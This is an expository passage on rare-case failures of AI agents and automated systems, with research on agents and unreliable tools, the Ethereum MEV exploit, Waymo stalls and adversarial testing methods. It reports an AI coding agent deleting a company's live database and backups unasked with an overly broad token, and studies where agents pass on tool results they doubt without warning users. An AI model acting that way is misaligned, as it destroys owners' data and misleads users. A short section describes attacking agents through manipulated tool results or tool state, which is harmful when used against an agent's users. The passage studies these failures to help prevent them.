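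People and programs routinely move files to existing folders, and the renaming rule doesn't affect those moves. The rule mattered here because the agent had misread an ordinary failure. Without the rule, the moves would probably have failed too, and the files would have stayed where they were.

In the best-documented case from 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a *staging* environment, which companies use for testing. PocketOS founder Jer Crane said that a single request to the hosting company Railway on 24 April deleted the live database and the backups attached to its storage volume.

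In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. It deleted a database without being told to, treating this as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Users could undo a deletion made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately and also made the backups appear to be gone.

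Railway did document that deletion through the API was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, an employee quotes that documentation to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. The employee explains that the 48-hour window, described on a different page, covered only deletions through the website. No AI agent is known to have been involved in that earlier loss, so the difference between the two routes probably misled people as well.

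Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours too.

The agent should not have deleted anything, and the token gave it far more access than the job required. These were the main causes of the incident, but the unusual rule determined how much damage the mistake did. If the deletion had gone through the website, PocketOS would have had two days to undo it.

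### An audit of real tools

Incidents become public when the damage is dramatic, so they don't show how often tools mislead agents without anyone noticing. Singh and colleagues looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. A language model compared the websites, documentation and code of biological databases to find places where information might go missing. An agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, then answered questions that depended on the missing information. The questions gave no hint that anything was wrong.

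Two of the researchers manually checked 198 test cases on 15 databases and confirmed 91 silent failures (46%). Of these, 52 arose in an API and 25 in a wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 instances, followed by faulty searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. The researchers counted only five instances in which the agent misinterpreted what it had received.

One failure resembled the heater example. The API of EMDB, an archive of electron-microscope data, capped its results, and the agent presented them as complete. In a different case, the data arrived intact but the agent misread the scale. ChIP-Atlas, a database on gene regulation, scores its findings as

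$$\text{score} = -10 \log_{10} q$$

where $q$ is an estimated rate of false discoveries. A score of 50 means that $q$ is 1 in 100,000, and a score of 100 means 1 in 10 billion. The agent took the score for a general measure of confidence.

The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but it often left out silent ones.

The researchers picked databases in which they already suspected problems and designed each question to expose one, so the 46% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. They also tested only one model. A stronger one might read the ChIP-Atlas score correctly, but it would still have no access to a field that the wrapper had discarded, unless it found another route to the data.

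### Tools that researchers break on purpose

Other studies start with working tools and make them misbehave. The faults are imitations, but researchers can put many models through the same ones.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has one normal version and four faulty ones, for a total of 2,000 tests. Some faults produce an error message, while others produce a correctly formatted result with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can be permanent or disappear when the agent retries. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when there is no route left.

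The average recovery rates for nine models were:

| | Fault disappears on retry | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result, no error message | 28% | 18% |

These models had instructions that warned them about tool failures and explained how to recover. Without the warning, they did much worse on silent faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked but only about 6% when a tool silently returned a wrong result. With the warning, it completed 25–28% of the tasks with silent faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, improved from 7–9% to 34–43%. Both models could therefore catch some silent faults that they missed when not told to expect them.

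Tian and colleagues wanted to know whether agents fail because they can't identify a problem or because they can't solve it. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks that involve faulty tools but can still be solved. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

The models' success rate depended heavily on the type of fault. On average, they solved 58% of tasks in which a tool changed the format of its answer, for example by adding a unit. They solved only 26% when the software between the agent and the tool dropped or altered the agent's arguments, so that a sensible request reached the tool as a different one.

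The researchers then ran 200 of the tasks with five models. The models scored about 35 to 50 percentage points higher with working tools than with faulty ones. Giving agents that had failed ten more rounds raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while instead giving them a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised scores by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the explanation.

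This is good evidence that identifying the fault was the harder part for these agents. The researchers gave generous help, though, because they knew both that the agent had failed and why. Without help, the models repeated a failed call in 44% to 76% of cases. Repeating a call works if the fault is temporary, but not if the call breaks a rule that always applies.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, mostly from 2025, on customer-service tasks, everyday services such as delivery, and search questions. A language model added disturbances to the tasks, following instructions that the researchers had tuned to harm one strong agent as much as possible while leaving every task solvable. Scores fell by 20.8% on average.

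Unreliable tools lowered scores more than unclear users did. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72% when the user was unclear or contradictory, and to 61% when the tools were unreliable. The researchers suggest this is because an agent can often guess what an unclear user meant but can only get information about the database through its tools.

In these tests, tools that failed outright did more harm than tools that returned incomplete results, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that silent faults are harder. The difference may depend on whether the tool starts working again. In ToolMaze, agents recovered from most errors that disappeared on retry but from only 38% of permanent ones. An incomplete result may also still contain what the task needs. For example, the first page of customers would have been enough if the manager had asked only about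 recent buyers.

### Why agents pass on results they doubt

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often a wrong tool result ends up in an agent's answer. They gave agents a web search for 418 factual questions, a sub-agent (a second language model) that summarized documents, and a tool that runs code for 300 arithmetic problems. They took each tool's normal result and changed the part that mattered to the answer.

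The *adoption rate* is how often the agent used the false content after receiving it. The *override rate* is the same figure for questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool. The averages for 14 models, with the most plausible errors, were:

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

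Adopting a wrong search result can be reasonable for an agent. People give agents search tools because a model's own knowledge may be out of date, and the false answers here were believable, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Agents had less reason to adopt unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, but they still did so 12.6% of the time when the researchers put such answers in the search results in place of the right ones.

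Arithmetic is a clearer test because the right answer doesn't change and the models could mostly work it out. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool. Yet it adopted the tool's altered result in 60.2% of the cases it could have solved alone.

The agents were also much more likely to rely on a number when it came from a tool. In a comparison of six models, they adopted 40.2% of the wrong results from the code tool but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the agent could call the tool itself, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

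Agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained the false result, although many had noticed a problem. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they then gave the wrong number. In 64% to 73% of those runs, they had also mentioned the correct number.

This complicates Tian and colleagues' conclusion that diagnosis is the main obstacle. Their agents usually recovered once someone told them what was wrong, whereas the Qwen models often had the evidence in their own reasoning and didn't act on it. Models may be more likely to act on an explicit statement from outside than on doubts in their own reasoning.

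Wrong tool results also did more damage in combination. Six models attempted 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when both tools worked, but only 20% to 26% when both returned altered results.

Agents can also rely on tools too little. Soni's *ToolFailBench* tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks. In many of them, the tools return values that a model would not guess, so an agent that prefers its own guess will fail. The best model used its tools properly 86.33% of the time. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between relying on tools too much and too little. When they told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, adoption of wrong results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

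### Whether stronger models do better

Larger models complete more tasks, but their ability to recover from faults grows more slowly. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in size, task completion with working tools rose by about 18 percentage points and the recovery rate by about 5. These figures are rough because the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size.

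Some newer models rarely accept wrong results from one tool but often accept them from another. In the arithmetic tests of Yang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of the altered results and Meta's Muse Glimmer 4.9%, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. With web search, Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% and Muse Glimmer 67.7%. On a smaller set of search questions, four leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted roughly half of the plausible wrong answers. On questions they could answer without searching, they adopted the wrong answer 33% to 40% of the time.

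The evidence on whether reasoning makes agents more robust is mixed. *AgentNoiseBench* concludes that models that reason at length before acting are no more robust, and often less so, because they build elaborate explanations around faulty information. The researchers attribute this to training data from which developers have removed such noise. But several of their own results suggest the opposite. With unreliable tools, Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 32% of its customer-service score when it did not reason at length and 22% when it did. GLM-4.6 lost 35% and 25%, respectively. In the study by Yang and colleagues, reasoning made both sizes of Qwen model less likely to adopt plausible errors with all three tools. Reasoning probably helps somewhat, at least when the agent can check the result.

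None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

### From accident to attack

Agents usually encounter corner cases by chance, but an outsider may be able to cause one deliberately, for example by controlling what a tool returns. Someone who runs a tool, or who can edit a source that it reads, could supply a false value or a false confirmation. Judging by the adoption rates, many agents would probably pass it on without comment. This doesn't require prompt injection, because the false result need not contain instructions.

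The other way is to influence the tool's state without changing the tool itself. In the heater example, anyone who could add enough ordinary customer records could partly control who appeared on the first page. The tool would treat every record as genuine data, and the search would still work as designed. This is closer to the attacks on KataGo, which used only legal moves.

Much more of the public evidence concerns accidents than attacks. Neither of the two incidents involved an attacker, and the ToolUniverse audit examined tools that nobody had tampered with. ToolMaze and ToolBench-X imitate everyday faults. *AgentNoiseBench* also imitates everyday problems, but its disturbances were tuned to do harm, so they fall between accident and attack. Yang and colleagues did not set out to simulate an attacker, although anyone who controlled a tool's results could do what they did.

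*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests accidents and attacks separately, using incomplete tool documentation as the accident and manipulated tool responses as the attack. Two later benchmarks focus on attacks. *ToolHazard* (2026) provides 28 simulated environments with points where a tester can insert an attack into the agent's task. *Trust No Tool* (2026) adapts 1,753 existing tasks into 7,012 malicious and harmless variants. It pairs each malicious variant with a safe one that looks almost the same, so testers can distinguish an agent that recognises danger from one that refuses everything.

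Attacks through the state of a legitimate tool seem to have received much less attention than attacks through its results. They would also be harder to spot in an agent's records, because every request and response would look normal.

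## Rare rules used against trading programs and driverless cars

In April 2023, two brothers obtained about $25 million from automated traders on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by creating a situation the traders' owners had not prepared for. That summer, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on them. In both cases, people deliberately put a system already in public use into an unusual state.

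People write most trading programs of this kind by hand, so the losses on Ethereum are not evidence of a flaw in machine learning. The mechanism is the same, though. A program depends on something that has always been true, and an opponent makes it false.

### How the trading programs work

Ethereum is a public record of transactions that grows by one *block* about every 12 seconds. A new transaction first waits in a public pool, where anyone can read it. The network picks a *validator* at random to propose the next block. Anyone can become a validator by depositing 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The order of transactions within a block affects prices, so controlling the order is worth money.

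Automated traders called MEV bots try to profit from this. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the most anyone can gain by adding, omitting or reordering transactions in a block. The brothers' lawyers describe the bots' method, the *sandwich trade*, in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024). A bot finds someone who is about to buy a token, buys the same token first, and sells it as soon as the other purchase pushes up the price.

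Suppose a bot buys tokens for 1,000 dollars and can sell them for 1,040 after the other purchase. If that purchase turns out to be a sale, the price collapses and the bot's tokens are worth almost nothing. When the probability of such a reversal is $q$, the average profit per trade is

$$40(1-q) - 1000q$$

This is positive as long as $q$ is below about 3.8%. If no trade has ever gone wrong, $q$ appears to be zero and the strategy looks safe. An opponent who can cause the reversal can wait for a large trade and then raise $q$ to 1.

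The bots depended on their trades staying in order and secret until the order was final. Most validators got their blocks through a program called MEV-Boost. A bot sent its two trades, with the other person's purchase between them, to a *builder*, who combined many such bundles into a block. A *relay* then showed the validator a summary of the block and the payment for using it. The relay was supposed to release the full contents only after the validator had signed the summary.

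MEV-Boost had been running for less than seven months. Ethereum added roughly 1.4 million blocks in that time, which gave the bots' owners little reason to worry. But nearly all of that experience would have come from validators who used the software as intended.

### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

The brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors allege that they planned the operation for months and learned how the victims' bots traded (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*). KataGo's attackers also studied their target beforehand by running its neural network.

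The brothers set up more than a dozen validators, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. When the network picked one of these validators, the brothers placed eight transactions as bait. The bots responded by spending about $25 million on tokens that, according to the indictment, few people traded.

The indictment alleges that the brothers then sent the relay a false signature, which caused it to reveal the block's contents. They replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought, so the bots could no longer sell theirs. The whole sequence took about 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports an example from the trial in which a bot exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

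According to the indictment, the bots' code included safeguards that should have cancelled the first purchase unless the expected transactions came immediately after it. The defence pointed out that the purchases had gone through anyway and that the indictment did not explain why. The defence also disputed that the tokens were hard to trade.

The lawyers mainly argued that the brothers had only done what the public code allowed. They said the brothers had made no false statement to the bots' owners, who could read the same code, and that the bots had lost the money through their own pre-programmed trades. The lawyers accepted that a regulation could forbid something the code allows, but said the indictment identified no such regulation.

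In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the charges because it needed more facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025). A three-week trial that autumn ended without a verdict. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and the related charges and closed the case without a retrial.

The relay's failure to check the false data made the scheme possible, but it also defeated the main charge, wire fraud. That charge requires a *material* misrepresentation, roughly a falsehood that could affect what its recipient does. Because the relay never checked the data, it "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", in Clarke's words.

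Clarke called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She also wrote that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She ruled only on whether the evidence could support these charges, not on whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law.

### Traffic cones and other ways to stop a car

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel publicised a simple way to disable driverless taxis from Waymo and its competitor Cruise. A traffic cone placed on the bonnet made the car stop until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the expansion of both companies' paid services, which California's regulator approved that August. Waymo called the protest vandalism.

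A car would hardly ever have a cone on its bonnet in ordinary driving, and no traffic rule covers the situation. Stopping was a reasonable response, because the cone might block a sensor or mean that something had gone wrong. The protesters relied on this normal response to uncertainty rather than on any driving error.

People have since used the same caution in other ways. In 2024, two men blocked a Waymo in San Francisco by standing in front of it while they asked the passenger for her phone number. A human driver might have reversed or edged forward. In 2025, the programmer Riley Walz announced that about 50 people had pranked Waymo by ordering cars to the same dead-end street at the same time. Any customer could make such a request, but it was unusual for so many to make it at once.

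### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut caused a much larger disruption without any attacker. It affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice first.

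These workers advise the car without taking control of it. The arrangement had worked during smaller outages, and the cars had little trouble early in this one. A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that by evening the cars were sending more requests than the staff could answer, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

Even a modest excess of requests can cause long delays. If the staff can answer 100 requests an hour, they will usually keep up with 90. But if requests arrive at 130 an hour, 120 cars are waiting after four hours, and a new request takes 72 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because it arises only when many cars need help at once.

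Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in one case emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City agencies told the state regulator about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. In the same filing, San Francisco cautioned that its records could not give a complete picture. Waymo told the regulator in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

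Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo gave the city data on stoppages, so the figure may count the same car more than once.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage. Cars that receive this alert don't need to ask for help at dark signals, the company said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check that Waymo added as a precaution, so the cars have to handle dark junctions well without it.

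In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that such conditions were unusual but foreseeable. He suggests that Waymo may also have managed its queue badly, for example by treating each car separately. Some stalled taxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff helped them mattered.

Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane should count as being in a safe state. Under the usual classification of automated driving, a level 4 car must be able to reach one without human help. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3.

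### Stopped school buses

A driverless car can also fail by continuing when a rule requires it to stop. American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving round the front of a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 violations by Waymo cars during the autumn term.

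Waymo changed its software in November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The company said nobody had been hurt and its cars should have behaved better. The Austin district reported further violations after the change, and federal accident investigators opened a separate inquiry in January 2026.

Waymo's engineers certainly knew this rule, which applies around buses every school day. It is rare only as a share of all driving, since most miles include no stopped bus. But a child may be crossing the road whenever it applies, so even a low failure rate is serious. The rule also limits how decisive developers can make cars. A more decisive car is less likely to block traffic by waiting too long at a dark signal, but it could hit a child if it moves too soon near a bus.

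### What a safe default costs

These cases differ greatly in who can bring about the unusual state and how much effort it takes:

| Situation | Who can cause it | Effort or cost | Effect of the cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered block | A validator whom the network has picked | Months of planning, large deposits and a penalty | The bot misses a small profit |
| Cone on a car | Anyone in the street | A cone | The car stops, as the protesters want |
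| Many orders to one street | A group of customers | Some organising | Refusing the orders may turn away real customers |
| City-wide dark signals | Usually nobody on purpose | None, if the power fails | Waiting cars block the streets |
| Stopped school bus | A bus driver on a normal route | None | The car waits, as the law requires |

The brothers deposited at least 416 ether, worth roughly $750,000 at the time, for 13 validators. Deposits are refundable apart from penalties, so the brothers were mostly tying up money rather than spending it. They also had to wait for the network to pick one of their validators. Protesters with cones could act whenever a driverless taxi came by, but each cone stopped only one car.

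Declining to trade is usually a good default for a bot. In the earlier example, the bot gives up 40 dollars to avoid losing 1,000. However, it must decline before its first purchase, because once it has bought the tokens, it can lose money whether it keeps or sells them. Declining can also help competitors, who could take the trades the bot passes up.

A car's decision to stop has consequences for everyone behind it. Let $q$ be the chance that continuing causes harm $H$, and let $C(n)$ be the cost of stopping when $n$ other cars have already stopped nearby. Stopping is the better choice when

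$$qH > C(n)$$

The first car to stop may delay a few drivers, but the fiftieth may block a fire engine's last open route. A car that treats $C$ as a small constant will therefore stop too readily in a blackout. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, made a similar point in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem".

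A driverless car's default of stopping is useful to someone who wants to cause disruption, because it is predictable and holds up other people. It seems best to make stops less disruptive, by having cars pull out of the traffic lane where they can and by giving emergency crews a quick way to move them. Making the cars less predictable would be a poor solution, since pedestrians depend on them to stop. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo and city officials agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

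### Does using a rule as written count as an attack?

Researchers who study games readily call a series of legal moves an attack. The term works well for Go, where the program enforces the written rules exactly, although players still disputed whether KataGo had really lost under its scoring rules. It works less well for Ethereum, where the participants disagreed about what the rules were.

The running code allowed what the brothers did. But prosecutors argued at a hearing in 2026 that MEV-Boost's published specifications described it as designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. The network had also penalised the brothers for submitting the invalid signature, and Clarke asked whether this penalty operated like a rule. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive", DL News reports. On that view, anyone could choose to submit an invalid signature if they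 accepted the penalty.

An advocacy group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), compared Ethereum with regulated exchanges in a brief supporting the brothers. Some courts have convicted traders on those exchanges of fraud for *spoofing*, or placing orders that they secretly intend to cancel. Those traders had agreed to binding rules against it, whereas Ethereum's validators agree to no terms. The brief also quotes Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, as saying that if code is law, both the bots and the brothers were playing a fair game. The bots, after all, made their money at the expense of ordinary users whose purchases they had seen in advance.

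The strongest evidence on the other side concerns the brothers' intent. Prosecutors say they hid their identities, set up shell companies and refused to return the money. The bots' owners testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow. This evidence was not enough to prove fraud without a material falsehood, but it does show that the brothers chose the situation to make the bots fail.

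That is enough to call it an attack for engineering purposes, whatever its legal status. By the same standard, the cone protests were attacks, but the power cut was not. There is reason for the legal standard to be stricter, since people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. Developers don't have to wait for a court to decide. Flashbots, the organisation behind MEV-Boost, released a fix within 24 hours, more than three and a half years before the court's ruling.

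## Searching for failures in games and simulators

Protesters, pranksters and a power cut exposed weaknesses in driverless cars on public streets. Developers would rather find such weaknesses in a simulator, where a failure wastes only computing time. But rare failures seldom appear when an agent runs in ordinary situations, so researchers have developed ways to search for them. They can train an opponent, learn to predict which situations are dangerous, or build a map of many different failures.

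### The limit of random testing

Random tests miss rare failures for the same reason that training does. If an agent fails in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, the chance that $n$ random tests all succeed is about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. A tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in $1/\varepsilon$ tests, and a 5% chance in $3/\varepsilon$ tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure.

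*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one crash caused by its self-driving car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it was worth deploying.

The same problem arises with less extreme standards. The DeepMind researchers trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing. Each agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median agent then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of finding even one fall.

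Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than finding one failure. The number of tests needed is about $p/s^2$ for a failure rate $p$ and a standard error $s$. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a language model that fails on one question in 100,000 would need ten million runs for a standard error of one in a million.

Random tests are also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36. The last version would not have been a safe choice either, because reliability rose and fell during training.

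### Training an opponent

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses with a method they call *victim-play*, which trains an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's own network starts with random weights. Unlike a self-play program, the adversary learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would teach it to imitate KataGo.

When the adversary looks ahead, it also uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a normal Go program assumes its opponent would choose moves the way it does. The adversary can therefore plan around a mistake that a sensible player would never make.

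A new adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and have no wins to learn from, so it trains against progressively stronger victims. Each time its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a later network from KataGo's published training history. After the last network, it faces deeper search, up to 131,072 visits a move in the ring attack. The adversary's network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so it can learn even from lost games.

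Victim-play produces a program that beats the victim, along with game records that people can study. Its main drawback is that training tends to settle on whichever weakness is easiest to find. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after blocking the pass attack. One successful attack therefore gives little idea of how many weaknesses remain.

### When an attack finds nothing

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) presents a closely related method, *approximate best response*, for estimating exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. The researchers freeze an agent and train an opponent that can consult the agent's policy during search. How much the opponent wins gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

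In small games, the researchers could compare this bound with the exact value. Neural-network opponents reached 86% to 97% of the exact value in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. In a much larger poker game, the trained opponent reached only 69% against a policy that always calls.

An opponent trained to exploit an agent finds far more of its weaknesses than one that is simply strong. In Leduc poker, an opponent trained this way won 93% of what was available from a weak agent. A policy that was almost impossible to exploit won only 30%, because it played safely and did not try to take advantage of the agent's mistakes.

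The chess results show that a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent can't be exploited. The opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent trained for 50,000 steps, but could not beat versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Those versions were surely exploitable too, since the agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above its fifth difficulty level. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. Training the opponent against weaker victims first, as in victim-play, is one way around this.

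In Go, the method worked no matter how much the agent searched. It exploited the same kind of scoring error as the pass attack, which a different team found in a separately trained program. The agent's network rated passing as so unlikely that the search ignored it until the end of the game, when the network rated it as a certain win. In one case, deeper search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but the agent had already examined the pass so many times that it passed anyway. The researchers' best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had forgotten how they ended.

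Both teams raised the difficulty by gradually giving the victim more search. The methods differ mainly in that Wang and colleagues also moved through successive versions of the victim's network. Wang and colleagues report that the later published version of the attack by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games against the agent without search and 65% when the agent used 800 visits of search. Their own attack worked against much deeper search, though the victim was a different program.

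More recent work uses trained opponents to track an agent's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate opponent for each seat at the table to play against Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, although the opponents may also have missed weaknesses in the later versions.

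A trained opponent is less useful in cooperative games, because it can ruin any partnership by refusing to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) solves this by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its behaviour would make sense with some possible partner. In a coin-collecting game, one agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent relied on players moving round each other clockwise, a convention that self-play had never tested because both copies followed it. With the adversary, each player waited for the other to get out of the way.

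### Learning where an agent will fail

Uesato and colleagues developed a method that needs no opponent, for tasks in which the tester chooses a starting situation and watches what the agent does. They tested the humanoid from various standing poses. They also tested agents that drove a simulated car round tracks of different shapes, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

The method starts from the agent's training records, which contain each episode's starting situation, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether it failed. A small neural network learns to predict the probability of failure from the first three. The tester then draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

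The researchers tested five agents in each task. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, with the range in brackets.

| | Random testing | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

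A simpler approach is to rerun the situations that made the agent fail in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one of the five agents because that agent had learned to handle all of those poses, though it still failed in others.

### From failures to a failure rate

A tester who concentrates on dangerous situations will see far more failures than a user would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

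$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,c_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if test $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x)$ is the probability of starting situation $x$ in ordinary use, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests. If a situation is ten times as likely in the tests as in ordinary use, each failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure.

Suppose a robot starts in an awkward pose 1% of the time and then falls in one case out of four. From its ordinary poses it falls once in 10,000. Its true failure rate is about 0.26%. The tester runs 10,000 tests but chooses awkward poses about a third of the time:

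| | Awkward poses | Ordinary poses |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary use | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of falling | 25% | 0.01% |
| Share of tests | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Weight of each fall | 0.0298 | 1.49 |
| Expected falls | 839 | 0.66 |
| Expected falls after weighting | 25 | 1 |

Without the weights, the tester would conclude that the robot falls about 8.4% of the time. The weighted total is 26 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

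The shares in the table come from a rule that Uesato and colleagues prove. If $f(x)$ is the chance of failure from situation $x$, the most precise estimate comes from choosing situations in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. It might seem better to choose them in proportion to the failure probability itself, but that turns out to be no better than random testing. The variance of the estimate depends on

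$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

With random testing, $q = p$ and the sum is the true failure rate, $\mu$. If tests are chosen in proportion to $p(x)f(x)$, then $q = pf/\mu$, and the sum is again $\mu$ if every situation has some chance of failure. In the example, 96% of the tests would then use awkward poses, and each fall from an ordinary pose would have a weight of 26, so the estimate would jump whenever one occurred.

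The square root gives the smallest possible sum, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\Big)^2$$

For the robot, this is about 0.00022, compared with 0.0026 for the other two choices, so the tester can reach the same precision with about a twelfth as many tests. The square root matters because chance affects the outcome. If the starting pose alone determined whether the robot fell, every $f(x)$ would be 0 or 1, and the square root would change nothing.

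A tester never knows $f$ exactly, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's estimate. They draw a situation at random and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, to be 95% sure that an estimate was within a factor of three of the truth.

Even with a poor predictor, the estimate is unbiased as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of selection. But if the predictor rates a dangerous situation as almost safe, failures there will be very rare in the tests and have enormous weights, so most estimates will be too low. The researchers suggest also running random tests and using their result if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

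### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

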